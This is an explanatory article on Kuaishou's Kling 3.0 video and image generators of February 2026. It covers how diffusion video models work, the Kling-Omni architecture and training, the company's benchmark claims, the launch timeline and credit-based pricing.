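# Kling 3.0: Kuaishou's video and image models of February 2026

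## How AI video generation works, and Kling before December 2025

Kling 3.0 is a family of four generative AI models, two for video and two for still images, that the Chinese company Kuaishou announced in early February 2026. A user types a description, or supplies pictures and sample footage, and the video models return a clip of up to 15 seconds. According to Kuaishou's *Kling AI Launches 3.0 Model* (2026), a clip can contain several shots, keep the same characters from one shot to the next, and include speech in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Spanish. Kling's versions up to the autumn of 2025 made shorter clips, and users had to do most of the joining and dubbing themselves. The release drew attention because it combined these features, because the service had more than 60 million creators by Kuaishou's count, and because ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a competing model,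 Seedance 2.0, in the same month. The Decoder's *Chinese AI video model Kling 3.0 takes another step* presented the release as progress toward "usable creative assets".

### From noise to video

Ten seconds of high-definition video (1080p, or 1,920 by 1,080 pixels) at 30 frames a second contain about 1.9 billion color values. A neural network that worked on all of them directly would need far too much computing power. Systems like Kling therefore use an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a video into a much smaller block of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder rebuilds the video from it. Developers train the two together until the rebuilt video closely matches the original. The latent keeps shapes, textures and movement, and leaves out fine detail that the decoder can fill in.

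Kuaishou (2024) said the first Kling used a "3D VAE", a variational autoencoder that compresses video across height, width and time. One frame is nearly the same as the next, so the encoder can save space by merging neighboring frames as well as neighboring pixels. "Variational" refers to a training method that ensures a small change in the latent's numbers gives a small change in the picture. Kuaishou published no compression factors in that statement, but openly published video models commonly shrink height and width eightfold and time fourfold. At those rates, the ten-second clip becomes a grid of 75 by 135 by 240 positions. With 16 numbers at each position, the latent is about a fiftieth of the size of the video.

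The generating itself takes place in this smaller space, by a process called diffusion. During training, developers take the latent *z* of a real clip and mix it with random noise *ε*. In one common version the mixture is

*z*ₜ = (1 − *t*)·*z* + *t*·*ε*

where *t* runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (nothing but noise). The network receives the mixture and has to predict the difference *v* = *ε* − *z*, the direction in which the noise lies. To make a new video, the system runs this backward. It starts from pure noise at *t* = 1, computes *v*, subtracts a small portion of it, and repeats, often for some dozens of steps. The decoder then turns the finished latent into frames.

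The steps have to be small because pure noise is compatible with countless videos. The network's best first prediction is close to an average of them all, so jumping to it would produce a blur. Each step narrows the range of possible videos, with the broad layout settling early and the fine detail late.

Kling's predicting network is a transformer, the design that also underlies chatbots, so the model is called a diffusion transformer. The network divides the latent into patches and updates each patch with information from others, an operation called attention. Some video models reduce computation by splitting attention into two steps, first among patches within each frame and then across time among patches at the same position. A ball flying across the picture changes position in every frame, so split attention connects its successive images only indirectly. Kuaishou chose full attention,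 in which every patch draws on every other across space and time at once, and credited this design for Kling's handling of fast objects and complicated human movement. Kuaishou called its version computationally efficient, but in plain full attention the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of patches, so a 15-second clip needs 2.25 times as much attention computation as a 10-second one.

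Text comes in through a separate encoder, which converts the user's description (the prompt) into vectors that the transformer's attention can reach alongside the patches. The training clips have captions, and from these the network picks up which pictures go with which words. Most diffusion systems then strengthen the effect of the prompt through what engineers call guidance. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the system exaggerates the difference between them:

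*v* = *v*(empty) + *w*·(*v*(prompt) − *v*(empty))

At *w* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction. Higher values make the video follow the prompt more closely but reduce variety and, past a point, naturalness. The Decoder's *Impressive Kling AI video generator now available internationally* (2024) reported that Kling's first web version also accepted negative prompts, which describe what the user does not want. A negative prompt usually replaces the empty prompt in the formula, so that each step moves away from it.

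### What the user supplies

Text-to-video generates a clip from a written description alone. In image-to-video, the user also supplies a picture, most often as the start frame. The clip opens on exactly that image, and the model generates what happens next. If the user also supplies an end frame, the clip finishes on that image, and the model has to generate a plausible sequence between the two.

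A reference is an image, video or voice sample that the output should resemble, but it doesn't fix any particular frame. If a photograph of an actor is used as a start frame, the video begins with the actor in that pose and lighting. When the same photograph is used as a reference, it determines only who appears, and the prompt specifies the setting and action.

Image-to-video was the main way people used Kling well before version 3.0. According to Kling AI, Zhang Di, the Kuaishou vice-president who headed the product, said in April 2025 that it made up about 85 percent of video creation on the service. Users favor it because a still image takes far less computing than a clip, so they can try out many stills and animate only a good one. This is also why Kuaishou, a company known for video, keeps developing image models.

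### Cuts, lips and stories

Within a single shot, a face stays the same largely because each frame is so similar to the one before. At a cut, the angle, distance and light all change at once, and almost the only thing that should stay the same is the person's identity. Text descriptions are too vague to preserve it, since "a woman of forty with short dark hair" fits millions of faces. If the user generates the two shots as separate clips, each also starts from its own random noise, so the model produces a different woman each time. A start frame helps with one shot, but a frontal portrait does not determine a profile, and the model has to make up whatever the picture leaves out. Several reference images from different angles reduce how much it has to make up but do not eliminate the problem.

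Speech is difficult to animate because of its timing. The lips shut completely for the sounds *p*, *b* and *m*, often for a tenth of a second or less, which is two or three frames at 30 frames a second. An autoencoder that merges four frames into one latent step has to preserve a closure shorter than that step. The jaw, cheeks, breathing and gestures also have to match the voice. When a user dubs a finished clip, software can redraw the mouth to fit the new sound, but the rest of the body still moves as it did before. The alternative is to generate sound and picture together, which Kling first did with Video 2.6 in December 2025. In a scene with two speakers, a model can also give a line to the wrong person.

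The computation needed for attention grows with the square of a clip's length, which makes long clips demanding to generate. A short clip can be extended by using its end as the start of the next, but this loses whatever has left the picture. If a character walks out of view before the join, the next clip may have no information about that person's coat. Small errors in color or in faces also carry forward and add up. Generators of this period often failed to keep characters and room layouts consistent in clips longer than about 16 seconds. Stories also need connected shots, but developers commonly cut their training footage at every edit, so that each example holds one continuous shot. This gives a model many examples of people walking but very few of a question in one shot being answered in the next.

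### Kuaishou

Kuaishou, the company behind Kling, is best known in China for its short-video app. Su Hua and Cheng Yixiao founded it in Beijing in 2011 around a tool for making GIFs and turned it into a video network in 2013. The app's main rival is Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Abroad, the app is called Kwai, and Brazil is a core market. Kuaishou has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since 2021, and a Chinese state fund holds a "golden share" in it, a small stake with special rights.

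An average of 410 million people used the Kuaishou app each day in 2025, and the company's revenue that year was RMB142.8 billion, according to Kuaishou's *Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. Advertising and live streaming made up 86 percent of revenue in 2024. Caixin's *Kuaishou Ramps Up AI Commercialization as Kling Revenue Hits $150 Million* (2026) put Kling's 2025 revenue at RMB1.04 billion, which was 0.7 percent of Kuaishou's total and more than the company had forecast internally.

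Short-video platforms have good reason to build video generators because their advertisers and creators need a constant supply of clips and their engineers have worked with video for years. In China Daily's *Video generation AI creating new niche* (2025), Ma Shicong, an analyst at the Beijing consultancy Analysys, pointed to that experience and to a hope for new sources of revenue amid fierce competition at home. Kuaishou had also built other large models before Kling. By June 2024 it had released a language model, KwaiYii, and an image generator, KeTu, which it later marketed as Kolors.

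### Kling from 1.0 to 2.5 Turbo

Kuaishou unveiled Kling on June 6, 2024. OpenAI had shown its video model, Sora, that February but had not yet opened it to the public, and Caixin's *Kuaishou Unveils a Rival to Sora That Produces Video From Text* (2024) placed Kling in a race among Chinese companies to catch up with Sora. Access to Kling began as a test inside KuaiYing, Kuaishou's editing app for users in China. Kuaishou said the model could make videos of up to two minutes at 1080p, but the web version of July 2024 made clips of up to ten seconds. Twenty months after the two-minute announcement, the advertised maximum for Kling 3.0 was still only 15 seconds.

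Kuaishou added image-to-video and video extension within weeks of Kling's launch, and at a Shanghai conference on July 6 it introduced a web version and control over start and end frames (Kuaishou, 2024). By July 25, more than a million people had applied for access and Kuaishou had admitted just over 300,000. That day it dropped the waiting list and opened the test version worldwide (Kuaishou, 2024). Every user then received 66 free credits a day, enough for about six videos. The model refused prompts on politically sensitive subjects such as protests or criticism of the Chinese government.

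Version 1.5, released in September 2024, let users make 1080p video in its professional mode. The Decoder also described a new tool called Motion Brush, which lets users set the movement of individual parts of an image. Version 1.6 followed on December 19 and adhered more closely to prompts, especially to the order of actions and to camera movements. Kuaishou claimed a 95 percent improvement for version 1.5 and a further 195 percent for image-to-video in version 1.6's high-quality mode, which Pandaily's *Kuaishou KLING 1.6 Model Releases* attributed to internal evaluations. Both percentages are hard for outsiders to interpret without knowing how they were measured.

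Multi-Elements, a feature from January 2025, probably matters more to Kling's later history than either version. Kling AI (2025) said it let creators keep characters, objects and settings consistent across generated videos. It was an early answer to the problem of changing faces, and the "elements" of Kling 3.0 descend from the same idea.

Kling 2.0, released in April 2025, improved motion and followed prompts more closely. It also let users add, remove or replace things in an existing clip by supplying text or an image, according to Kuaishou's *Kling AI Advances to the 2.0 Era*. The company said the model beat Sora and other rivals at the time on some measures. Version 2.1, released at the end of May, was partly about reducing cost. Kuaishou's *Kling AI Celebrates First Anniversary* (2025) listed a standard mode at 720p, a high-quality mode at 1080p and a more expensive Master edition. In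 the autumn, 2.5 Turbo matched the color, lighting and texture of a reference image more closely and lowered the price again. Kuaishou's *Kling AI Launches 2.5 Turbo Video Model* listed a five-second 1080p clip at 25 credits, down from 35.

Use of the service grew quickly over the same year. The April figures in the table come from Kuaishou's *Kling AI Advances to the 2.0 Era* (2025), except the number of videos, which comes from Kling AI's *From Vision to Screen*. The December figures come from Kuaishou's *Kling AI Annualized Revenue Run Rate Hits USD240 Million in December 2025* (2026).

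| Date | Users or creators | Videos made so far | Business customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | over 22 million | 168 million | – | Kuaishou, Kling AI |
| July 2025 | over 45 million | over 200 million | over 20,000 | China Daily |
| December 2025 | over 60 million | over 600 million | over 30,000 | Kuaishou |

These are all running totals from the company, and none shows how many people used Kling in a given month. Between April and July the number of people doubled, but all users together made only about 32 million more videos, a little over one per new user. Many of the new accounts must have been nearly idle, unless Kuaishou changed how it counted when it switched from "users" to "creators". In the second half of the year, the number of creators rose by a third while the number of videos tripled, which suggests much heavier use per person. Cheaper clips and the new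 December models may both have contributed, but the totals are too coarse to separate their effects.

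## December 2025: the Kling O1 and Video 2.6 models

Kuaishou released two video models in the first week of December 2025, an occasion it named "Omni Launch Week". Kling O1, announced on December 1, accepted combinations of text, images and footage but made only silent clips. Video 2.6, released on December 3, generated sound together with the picture but could not reuse a saved character. Kling 3.0 merged the two lines in February 2026. Most of what outsiders know about how Kling 3.0 probably works comes from a paper about O1 that Kuaishou's engineers published on December 18, 2025.

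### O1: pictures and footage as part of the sentence

The idea behind O1 dates from April 2025, when Kuaishou introduced Kling 2.0. Gai Kun, the senior vice-president who presented it, argued that text alone cannot convey visual information well enough. He proposed a "multi-modal visual language", or MVL, in which an uploaded image or clip can take the place of a word in a text prompt. He called this element a "multi-modal-document as a word". A user can write "change the background in this video to this image" and attach both files, which is easier than describing a particular street or camera movement. Gai expected prompts to include voices and motion paths later. Kuaishou first used the idea in an editing function in version 2.0, and with O1 such prompts became the normal way to use the model.

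According to Kling AI's *KLING VIDEO O1 User Guide* (2025), a user could supply either up to seven images or elements, or one video of 3 to 10 seconds with up to four images or elements. Each element could combine up to four pictures of the same person or object from different angles. The user could choose a length of 3 to 10 seconds for the finished clip.

Many of O1's functions used existing footage. It could remove a passer-by, change the weather, restyle a scene as a watercolor or put a green screen behind an actor. Editors normally do such work by masking, or marking an object's outline across frames, but O1 needed only a written instruction. It could also generate the shot before or after a given clip, show the same scene from a new angle, or transfer a person's movements to a character in a photograph. Users could ask for several changes in one prompt, which was convenient and could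 also limit errors, because each separate edit regenerates the video and can add more.

O1 offered more control than the older 2.5 Turbo but cost more. At 1080p, it cost 8 credits per second, or 12 if the user supplied a video, so a five-second clip cost 40 or 60 credits, compared with 25 for 2.5 Turbo.

Kuaishou (2025) announced that O1 "definitively resolves" the problem of keeping characters and scenes consistent. Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Omni Model User Guide* (2026), published two months later, contradicts this by presenting a "significant improvement in element consistency" over O1 as a main selling point.

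### Video 2.6: picture and sound together

Video 2.6 produced speech, sound effects and background noise in the same pass as the picture, according to Kuaishou's *Kling AI Launches Video 2.6 Model with "Simultaneous Audio-Visual Generation" Capability* (2025). Kling AI's *KLING VIDEO 2.6 User Guide* includes examples of singing, rapping, ocean waves, footsteps and a knife slicing. Users started from text or an image and could turn the sound off.

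In other respects, Video 2.6 was closer to the older versions of Kling. According to Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Model User Guide* (2026), it had no multi-shot mode, could not combine a start frame with an element, and did not let users set the length of a clip freely. It also did not support matching lines to speakers in scenes with three or more characters.

In December, neither model was well suited to making the same character speak in several scenes. O1 could keep the character's face consistent, but users had to get the voice from elsewhere. Video 2.6 could generate the voice but needed a carefully prepared start frame for every new shot.

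### How Kling-Omni builds a clip

*Kling-Omni Technical Report* (Chen, Ci and colleagues, 2025) describes the system behind O1 as a chain of a prompt enhancer, a generator and a super-resolution network.

The prompt enhancer is a multimodal language model, which can take in images and video as well as text. It interprets the user's request and rewrites it to suit the generator. It is needed because video models learn from detailed captions, but people tend to type a few words. If someone uploads a street scene and writes "make it night", an enhancer might describe the lit windows, headlights and dark sky, and add that the people and camera movement should stay as they are. But the generator follows the enhancer's interpretation, so if the enhancer misunderstands the request, the error carries through to the video.

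Chen and colleagues also experimented with a stronger vision-language model for interpreting requests. In one demonstration, the system used GPS coordinates to place a person at the Eiffel Tower. In another, it changed the light and shadows on a mountain in response to the instruction "6 hours later". It could also take a hand-drawn arrow as the path a character should follow. The online version had none of these features in December. The few selected examples don't show how often the method fails.

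The second part, the generator, is a diffusion transformer that represents words, reference images and reference footage as tokens in one shared space. A token is a vector, a list of numbers that stands for a piece of text or a patch of a picture. The transformer connects the tokens through attention, whose standard formula is

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) · *V*

Each token supplies a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V*. The length of a key is *d*. Multiplying a token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant that other token is. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the result is the weighted average of the values. A noisy patch that is about to become a cheek can therefore give most of its weight to the tokens of the cheek in a reference photograph.

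The same mechanism lets a single network both generate and edit. For text-to-video, the network receives only words and noise. When a user edits a clip, the network also receives the tokens of the original footage and uses them for everything the instruction leaves unchanged. The formula does not guarantee a faithful copy. The network has to learn from examples to take the face from a portrait but not the lighting, or a dancer's movements but not the clothes.

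References also require more computation. A five-second reference video adds about as many tokens as a five-second output at the same resolution, which quadruples the number of token pairs that full attention compares. That would explain why O1 allowed fewer images alongside a reference video and charged 50% more, although Kuaishou has not given its reasons.

The third part, a separate super-resolution network, adds detail to the generator's low-resolution output to produce the final version. Full attention would take a lot of computation here, since doubling the width and height gives four times as many patches and sixteen times as many pairs of patches. Chen and colleagues therefore use windowed attention, in which each patch draws only on others within a limited block. With 100,000 patches and windows of 1,000, the number of pairs falls from 10 billion to 100 million. The restriction does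 little harm at this stage because the generator has already set the overall layout, and the texture of skin or cloth depends mostly on what is nearby. Networks of this type usually shift the windows from one layer to the next so that information can cross their borders.

The super-resolution network uses the user's references again, so it can take fine details such as lettering from the original picture instead of generating new ones. The references stay the same while the video changes at each diffusion step, so the network saves computation by calculating the reference tokens' keys and values once and caching them. To keep the cached values valid, information flows only from the references to the video. If the reference tokens attended to the noisy video, they would change with it.

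### Training in stages

Kuaishou's engineers trained the generator in several stages. They pre-trained it to make video from text and from images, then fine-tuned it, first on more complicated tasks, including generation from references and editing, and then on a smaller selection of high-quality examples. Up to this point the network learned by imitating existing videos. The weakness of this method is that all inaccuracies count much the same in the training error, whereas viewers will overlook a slightly wrong shade of green but not a hand with six fingers.

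The engineers addressed this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of videos made from the same prompt. In each pair, people have preferred one video and rejected the other. Chen and colleagues do not print the formula they used. In its general form for diffusion models, adapted to the direction *v* that the network predicts, the loss is

*L* = −log σ(−*β* · [*D*(preferred) − *D*(rejected)])

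averaged over many pairs, noise levels and samples of noise. For each video,

*D* = ‖*v* − *v*(new)‖² − ‖*v* − *v*(old)‖²

The old model is a frozen copy of the network from before this stage, and the new model is the one in training. Both predict *v* from the same video mixed with the same noise. The double bars denote the size of the error, so *D* is negative if the new model predicts that video better than the old one and positive if it does worse. The loss falls when *D* is lower for the preferred video than for the rejected one. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the new model ranks the pair as people did. The constant *β* sets how much a given difference counts.

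The two models start out identical, so both values of *D* are zero, σ(0) is one half and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training brings *D* to −0.01 for the preferred video and +0.01 for the rejected one. With an illustrative *β* of 100, the expression inside σ becomes 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. Further improvement on this pair then lowers the loss only slightly, so training concentrates on pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

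The method takes fairly little compute because it needs only a noisy mixture of each existing video, while other forms of reinforcement learning have to generate complete new videos throughout training. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two values of *D*, so it can fall even while the model gets worse at both videos, as long as it gets worse faster at the rejected one. Engineers therefore have to monitor output quality separately.

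The last stage made the model faster through distillation, in which a "student" network is trained to reproduce the results of a slower "teacher". Chen and colleagues used it to reduce the number of evaluations, or complete runs of the network, from 150 per clip to 10. If Kling-Omni used ordinary guidance, with two evaluations per step, the original 150 would correspond to 75 steps.

They did this in two phases. In the first, trajectory matching, the student learns to reach in one jump the point the teacher reaches after many small steps. Long jumps can cause blur, so the second phase, distribution matching, compares the student's results as a group with the teacher's and pushes them toward what the teacher would plausibly have made. The user's waiting time may fall by less than a factor of fifteen, since the prompt enhancer and the decoder also take time. Distilled models also often produce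 less varied results than their teachers.

### What the model learned from

Ordinary captioned video is enough to train a text-to-video model, but examples for editing are much harder to find because hardly anyone films the same scene twice with a single difference. Chen and colleagues combined three kinds of material: existing real-world data, images and videos found by automated internet searches for related meanings or the same subject, and synthetic examples made with Kuaishou's own image-editing and video-understanding models.

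Chen and colleagues call one technique reverse synthesis. It starts from a real video and constructs the input to go with it. They give few details, but engineers might, for example, take a real clip of a man in a red coat, use an editing model to turn the coat blue, and train the generator to reproduce the original from the edited clip and the instruction "make the coat red". Any flaws from the editing model would then be in the input, so the generator would still learn to produce natural footage.

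Filters removed much of the raw material. The first checks discarded duplicates, damaged files, sexual content and videos that were too short or too low in resolution. Others measured blur, jitter and compression noise, and excluded clips in which too little happened. The last checks tested whether captions matched the footage, whether reference images resembled the people in the video, and whether edits matched their instructions.

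The engineers also removed clips with abrupt scene changes or incoherent transitions between shots, which keeps a model from inserting random cuts into a continuous shot. The filter can't have removed every cut, though, because Chen and colleagues show O1 turning a grid of storyboard pictures into a sequence of several shots. O1 still had no multi-shot mode that let users plan cuts.

Chen and colleagues do not give the model's parameter count, the usual measure of its size, or name the sources of their data. Outsiders cannot use the paper to reproduce Kling-Omni or to tell whether the training set included copyrighted films or videos that users posted on Kuaishou's own app.

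### Kuaishou's blind test

To compare O1 with its competitors, Kuaishou assembled more than 500 test cases featuring people, cartoon characters, animals, clothes and props. Some added difficulties such as complex actions, wide angles or several elements at once. In a Good-Same-Bad comparison, experts and professional annotators watched the output of two models side by side and marked O1's as better, the same or worse. They considered the quality of movement, how closely the video followed the prompt and how well it preserved the subject's identity. In editing tasks they also checked whether the rest of the clip had stayed the same. Chen and colleagues describe the test as double-blind, which normally means neither the judges nor the people running the session know which model made which video.

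The rival models were Google's video model Veo 3.1 and Aleph, an editing model from the American company Runway. The percentages below come from a Kuaishou chart reproduced in The Decoder's *Kling's Video O1 launches as the first all-in-one video model*. Chen and colleagues present results for the same tasks and rivals, probably from the same test, though neither source confirms this.

| Task | Rival | O1 better | Same | O1 worse | Ratio given by Kuaishou |
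|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from reference images | Veo 3.1 | 62% | 32% | 6% | 247% |
| Editing an existing video | Runway Aleph | 61% | 29% | 10% | 230% |

The ratios are easy to misunderstand. The Decoder wrote that evaluators preferred O1 to Aleph "in 230 percent of cases", which is impossible. The figures fit a formula that adds the ties to both sides:

(better + same) / (worse + same)

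This gives 94/38, or 247 percent, for Veo and 90/39, or about 231 percent, for Aleph, where the small discrepancy is probably due to rounding. Excluding ties, O1 won about ten times as often as it lost against Veo and six times as often against Aleph, so Kuaishou's method makes O1's lead look smaller.

Margins this wide are very unlikely to be luck, even if each comparison used only a fraction of the 500 cases. The greater concern is that Kuaishou chose the cases, criteria and opponents. The test concentrated on references and editing, O1's specialties. None of the criteria covered sound, which Veo 3.1 could generate and O1 could not. Chen and colleagues do not mention whether they muted Veo's videos. If they left the sound on, the judges would have known which model they were watching. They also do not report the number of judges or the number of cases in each comparison.

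Some outside evidence also favors O1 for editing. Wizwand's *Video Editing on RefVIE-Bench*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores from March 2026 for editing with reference images. O1 scored 3.99 overall, ahead of Kiwi-Edit at 3.31 and Runway Aleph at 3.29. Its lead over Aleph was large in identity consistency (4.75 against 3.79) and small in general video quality (2.75 against 2.58). The scores appear to come from the developers of Kiwi-Edit, who had no obvious reason to favor Kling, but the page does not describe the scoring method. The pattern is plausible for a model designed around references, and it suggests that Kuaishou's overall margin reflects control more than picture quality.

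### What is known about the architecture of 3.0

Kuaishou appears never to have published a technical report on Kling 3.0, though the evidence is indirect. Two research papers from November 2026, *Découpage* and *CAST-Bench*, deal with multi-shot video with sound, the field in which 3.0 competed. Both cite the Kling-Omni report, but for 3.0 they cite only the press release. They would presumably have cited a technical report on 3.0 if there had been one.

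Kuaishou stated that 3.0 builds on O1 and 2.6, follows the MVL idea and handles its tasks in a "single, native multimodal architecture". Video 3.0 succeeds 2.6, and Video 3.0 Omni succeeds O1. Both came out of what Kling AI calls a deeply integrated training framework. Kling AI's *All You Need to Know About Kling VIDEO 3.0* (2026) adds that the model processes text, images and audio "as a single stream of information".

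Taken literally, this last phrase would mean that Kuaishou extended Kling-Omni's shared space to sound, with audio tokens alongside those for words and pictures. This is a reasonable guess, and such a design would suit matching lips to speech. But the phrase comes from a promotional article that also credits the model with algorithms that "track every pixel", which doesn't fit a network that works on compressed patches. The word "unified" is no more reliable. Kuaishou used it to promote O1 in December, but by February Kling AI's *Everything You Need to Know About Kling VIDEO 3.0 Omni* (2026) presented O1 as an example of the earlier approach, with "specific modules for different tasks".

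The published limits of 3.0 Omni are better evidence of continuity. It accepted the same number of images and length of reference video as O1, and Kling AI referred users to the O1 guide for editing because the functions worked the same way. 3.0 Omni therefore probably kept O1's general method of feeding references into a diffusion transformer. It probably also kept a prompt enhancer and a super-resolution stage, since the reasons for having them had not changed, but Kuaishou has not confirmed either.

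Other details from December may not apply to Kling 3.0. Kuaishou may have changed the number of evaluations, the size of the network or the preference training without announcing it, and the scores against Veo 3.1 and Aleph apply only to O1. The training data must have changed in at least one respect, because a model that cuts between planned shots needs many examples of coherent cuts, probably with a description of each shot. A filter designed mainly to protect continuous footage would no longer have been enough.

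It is also unclear whether Video 3.0 and Video 3.0 Omni are two networks or one network with two sets of controls. The merger of O1 and 2.6 was incomplete at launch. Omni could generate sound when it started from text or images, but its output was still silent when the user supplied a video, which every editing task required.

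## February 2026: the four models, who could use them and what they cost

Kling 3.0 reached its first subscribers on February 4, 2026. Kuaishou issued press releases from Beijing on February 5 and from Hong Kong on February 6, so sources differ on the launch date. A fact sheet that Kling AI published in mid-2026 uses February 5, and Kuaishou's annual results give only the month.

### Three days in February

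TestingCatalog's *Kling AI prepares to release Kling 3.0 video generation model* described a preview of the video model for a limited group before the public had access. On February 4, Kling AI introduced the model in a post on X with the slogan "Everyone a Director. It's Time.", which ForkLog's *Sora rival masters complex video editing* reproduced. The Decoder reported that subscribers to Ultra, Kling's most expensive individual plan, had exclusive early access through the company's website.

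The models went live late at night in China. According to *Kling O3实测* ("Kling O3 tested"), a review from the AI vendor 302.AI, Kuaishou held no launch event, but the models drew intense discussion on AI forums abroad within hours.

Ultra subscribers may not have been the only early users. *Kling 3.0 Launches on Higgsfield as Best video generator in 2026* (2026), a promotional text for a platform that offers other companies' video models, advertised early access there the same day. The advertisement is weak evidence of how many Higgsfield customers could use the model.

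In its Beijing announcement of February 5, issued under the Kling AI name, Kuaishou confirmed early access for Ultra subscribers and promised that the models would "soon be available to the public". 心月 (2026), in *可灵3.0系列模型正式上线 真实感和叙事能力全面升级*, reported that "black gold" members, apparently the Chinese service's counterpart to Ultra subscribers, could use the models and that a full release would follow shortly. The Hong Kong announcement a day later was nearly the same text, with Kuaishou's stock codes and a warning to investors about forward-looking statements. Kling AI's user guides for the two video models also date from February 6.

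Kuaishou does not appear to have published the date when subscribers on other plans got access. The Decoder cited the YouTube channel Theoretically Media, which had early access and expected the other plans to follow within a week. Wider access had come by the middle of the year, since Kling AI's fact sheet lists 4K video for every paid plan and the 3.0 series were the only Kling models that could produce it.

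### The four models

The table shows the models as Kuaishou launched them. "2K" and "4K" stand for pictures roughly 2,000 and 4,000 pixels wide.

| Model | Predecessor | Inputs | Output | Maximum length | Maximum resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video 3.0 | Video 2.6 | Text, start and end frames, elements | Video, with or without sound | 15 seconds | 1080p |
| Video 3.0 Omni | Kling O1 | Text, images, elements, one video | Video, with or without sound | 15 seconds | 1080p |
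| Image 3.0 | Probably Image 2.1 | Text, up to 10 images | Still images | – | 2K |
| Image 3.0 Omni | Probably Image O1 | Text, up to 10 images | Single images or related sets | – | 4K |

We inferred the image models' predecessors from their names, since Kling's range already included Image 2.1 and Image O1 and the video models follow the same pattern. Kuaishou's announcements credited the two new image models jointly with "2K and 4K" output, but the fact sheet limits Image 3.0 to 2K, and another Kling AI page also presents direct 4K output as an Omni addition. *Kling IMAGE 3.0 Model User Guide* (2026) gives the limit of ten reference images for Image 3.0, and the fact sheet gives the same limit for Omni.

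Both video models can start from text or a picture and produce several shots with sound, and both let the user choose any length from 3 to 15 seconds. They differ mainly in the material a user can supply. With Video 3.0, the user typically uploads a start frame and attaches saved elements to it. Omni can build a scene from several images and elements without a start frame, and it can edit existing footage.

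According to Kling AI's launch guide, that footage could be no larger than 200 megabytes and 2K in resolution, and O1's ten-second limit still applied. Omni's own clips could therefore be too long for its editing functions. To change the weather in a 15-second scene, for example, a user first had to trim the clip or split it, and if it was split, the rain might not look the same in both halves.

### What Kuaishou claimed

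Kuaishou advertised the release as the start of "an Era Where Everyone Can Be a Director". In its announcements, the company promised that characters, objects and scenes would stay coherent, that logos and captions would remain readable in motion, and that people would look lifelike and perform expressively. It credited Omni with "unmatched consistency". In the guide to Video 3.0, Kling AI called combining a start frame with element references a "World's First". 心月, whose report closely follows the company's language, went further and described Omni's output as good enough to deliver directly as professional film and television work.

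Anyone with access could easily check some of these claims, such as whether the model could make a 15-second clip or generate Korean speech. "Unmatched" is a claim about competitors, but neither announcement named a competitor or included a test result. By contrast, Kuaishou had published a blind comparison for O1 in December.

The announcements also repeated Kuaishou's totals as of December 2025: more than 60 million creators, 600 million videos and 30,000 business clients. That is about ten videos per creator since June 2024. The figures predate Kling 3.0, so they are not evidence of demand for it.

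### The confusion over 4K

Kling AI's launch post listed 4K under "Enhanced Image Generation", as quoted in No Film School's *Kling 3.0 Announced As the AI Video Model Slop Wars Continue*. The two press releases mentioned 4K only for the image models, and both video guides listed 720p and 1080p as the resolution options. Several accounts from the first days still described Kling 3.0 as producing 4K video, including the Higgsfield promotion, which advertised "4K visuals".

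The mistake was easy to make because Kuaishou used one name for four models and listed their features together. The difference matters when planning a production because a 4K frame has four times as many pixels as a 1080p frame. Kuaishou didn't add a 4K video mode until later in 2026.

### Prices in credits

Kling charges for video by the second. These were the launch rates in credits per second:

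| Type of clip | 720p | 1080p |
|---|---|---|
| Without audio | 6 | 8 |
| With native audio | 9 | 12 |
| With native audio and voice control (Video 3.0) | 11 | 14 |
| With a video as input, without audio (Omni) | 12 | 16 |

Voice control, which let users choose how a character sounds, added 2 credits per second at either resolution. Omni's price list had no such surcharge, although users could attach voices to its elements too. Otherwise the two models cost the same for clips made without input footage.

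A 15-second clip at 1080p with sound cost 15 × 12 = 180 credits. A five-second clip with sound and voice control cost 5 × (12 + 2) = 70 credits, and a silent five-second clip at 720p cost 30. Editing ten seconds of footage at 1080p cost 160 credits.

Adding sound raised the price by half at both resolutions. 1080p cost only a third more than 720p for 2.25 times as many pixels, so the higher resolution was fairly good value. Using input footage doubled the silent rate, so the ten-second edit cost 40 credits more than with O1.

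A silent five-second clip at 1080p cost 40 credits, the same as with O1 but more than the 25 credits for 2.5 Turbo. A clip with sound cost 60. A user who only wanted to animate a photograph for a few seconds had little reason to pay more unless the newer model's picture was clearly better.

The price per second was the same for clips of any length, so a 15-second clip cost three times as much as a five-second one. If Kling 3.0 uses full attention, as the first Kling did, the longer clip needs nine times as much attention computation. If a long clip went wrong near the end, for example because a character's hand melted in the thirteenth second, the user might have to spend another 180 credits to generate it again. Kling AI promises in its fact sheet that failed generations use no credits, but this presumably covers technical failures and not clips the user dislikes.

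### Prices in dollars

The price of a credit depended on the subscription. The table below applies the February credit rates to the monthly renewal prices in Kling AI's *Kling 3.0 Credit Cost* (2026), dated July 28, 2026. Subscription prices may have differed in February. New subscribers paid less for their first month.

| Plan | Monthly price | Credits per month | 15-second clips (1080p, with sound) | Cost per clip |
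|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $8.80 | 660 | 3 | $2.40 |
| Pro | $32.56 | 3,000 | 16 | $1.95 |
| Premier | $80.96 | 8,000 | 44 | $1.82 |
| Ultra | $159.99 | 26,000 | 144 | $1.11 |

The 70-credit clip with voice control cost 93 cents on the Standard plan and 43 cents on Ultra. Unused monthly credits expired, so these figures assume that the subscriber used every credit. An Ultra subscriber who made only 20 of the long clips in a month paid $8 for each. Subscribers who ran out could buy extra credits, valid for two years. The smallest packs cost about $1.52 per 100 credits, more per credit than any monthly plan.

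Kling AI advertised the Standard plan as enough for 33 videos at 720p, or 20 credits per video. At the launch rates, 20 credits bought just over three seconds of silent footage from Video 3.0, so the estimate probably refers to an older model. A Standard subscriber could make 22 silent five-second clips a month with Video 3.0 at 720p, or 14 with sound. The free Basic plan had no monthly credits and did not allow commercial use.

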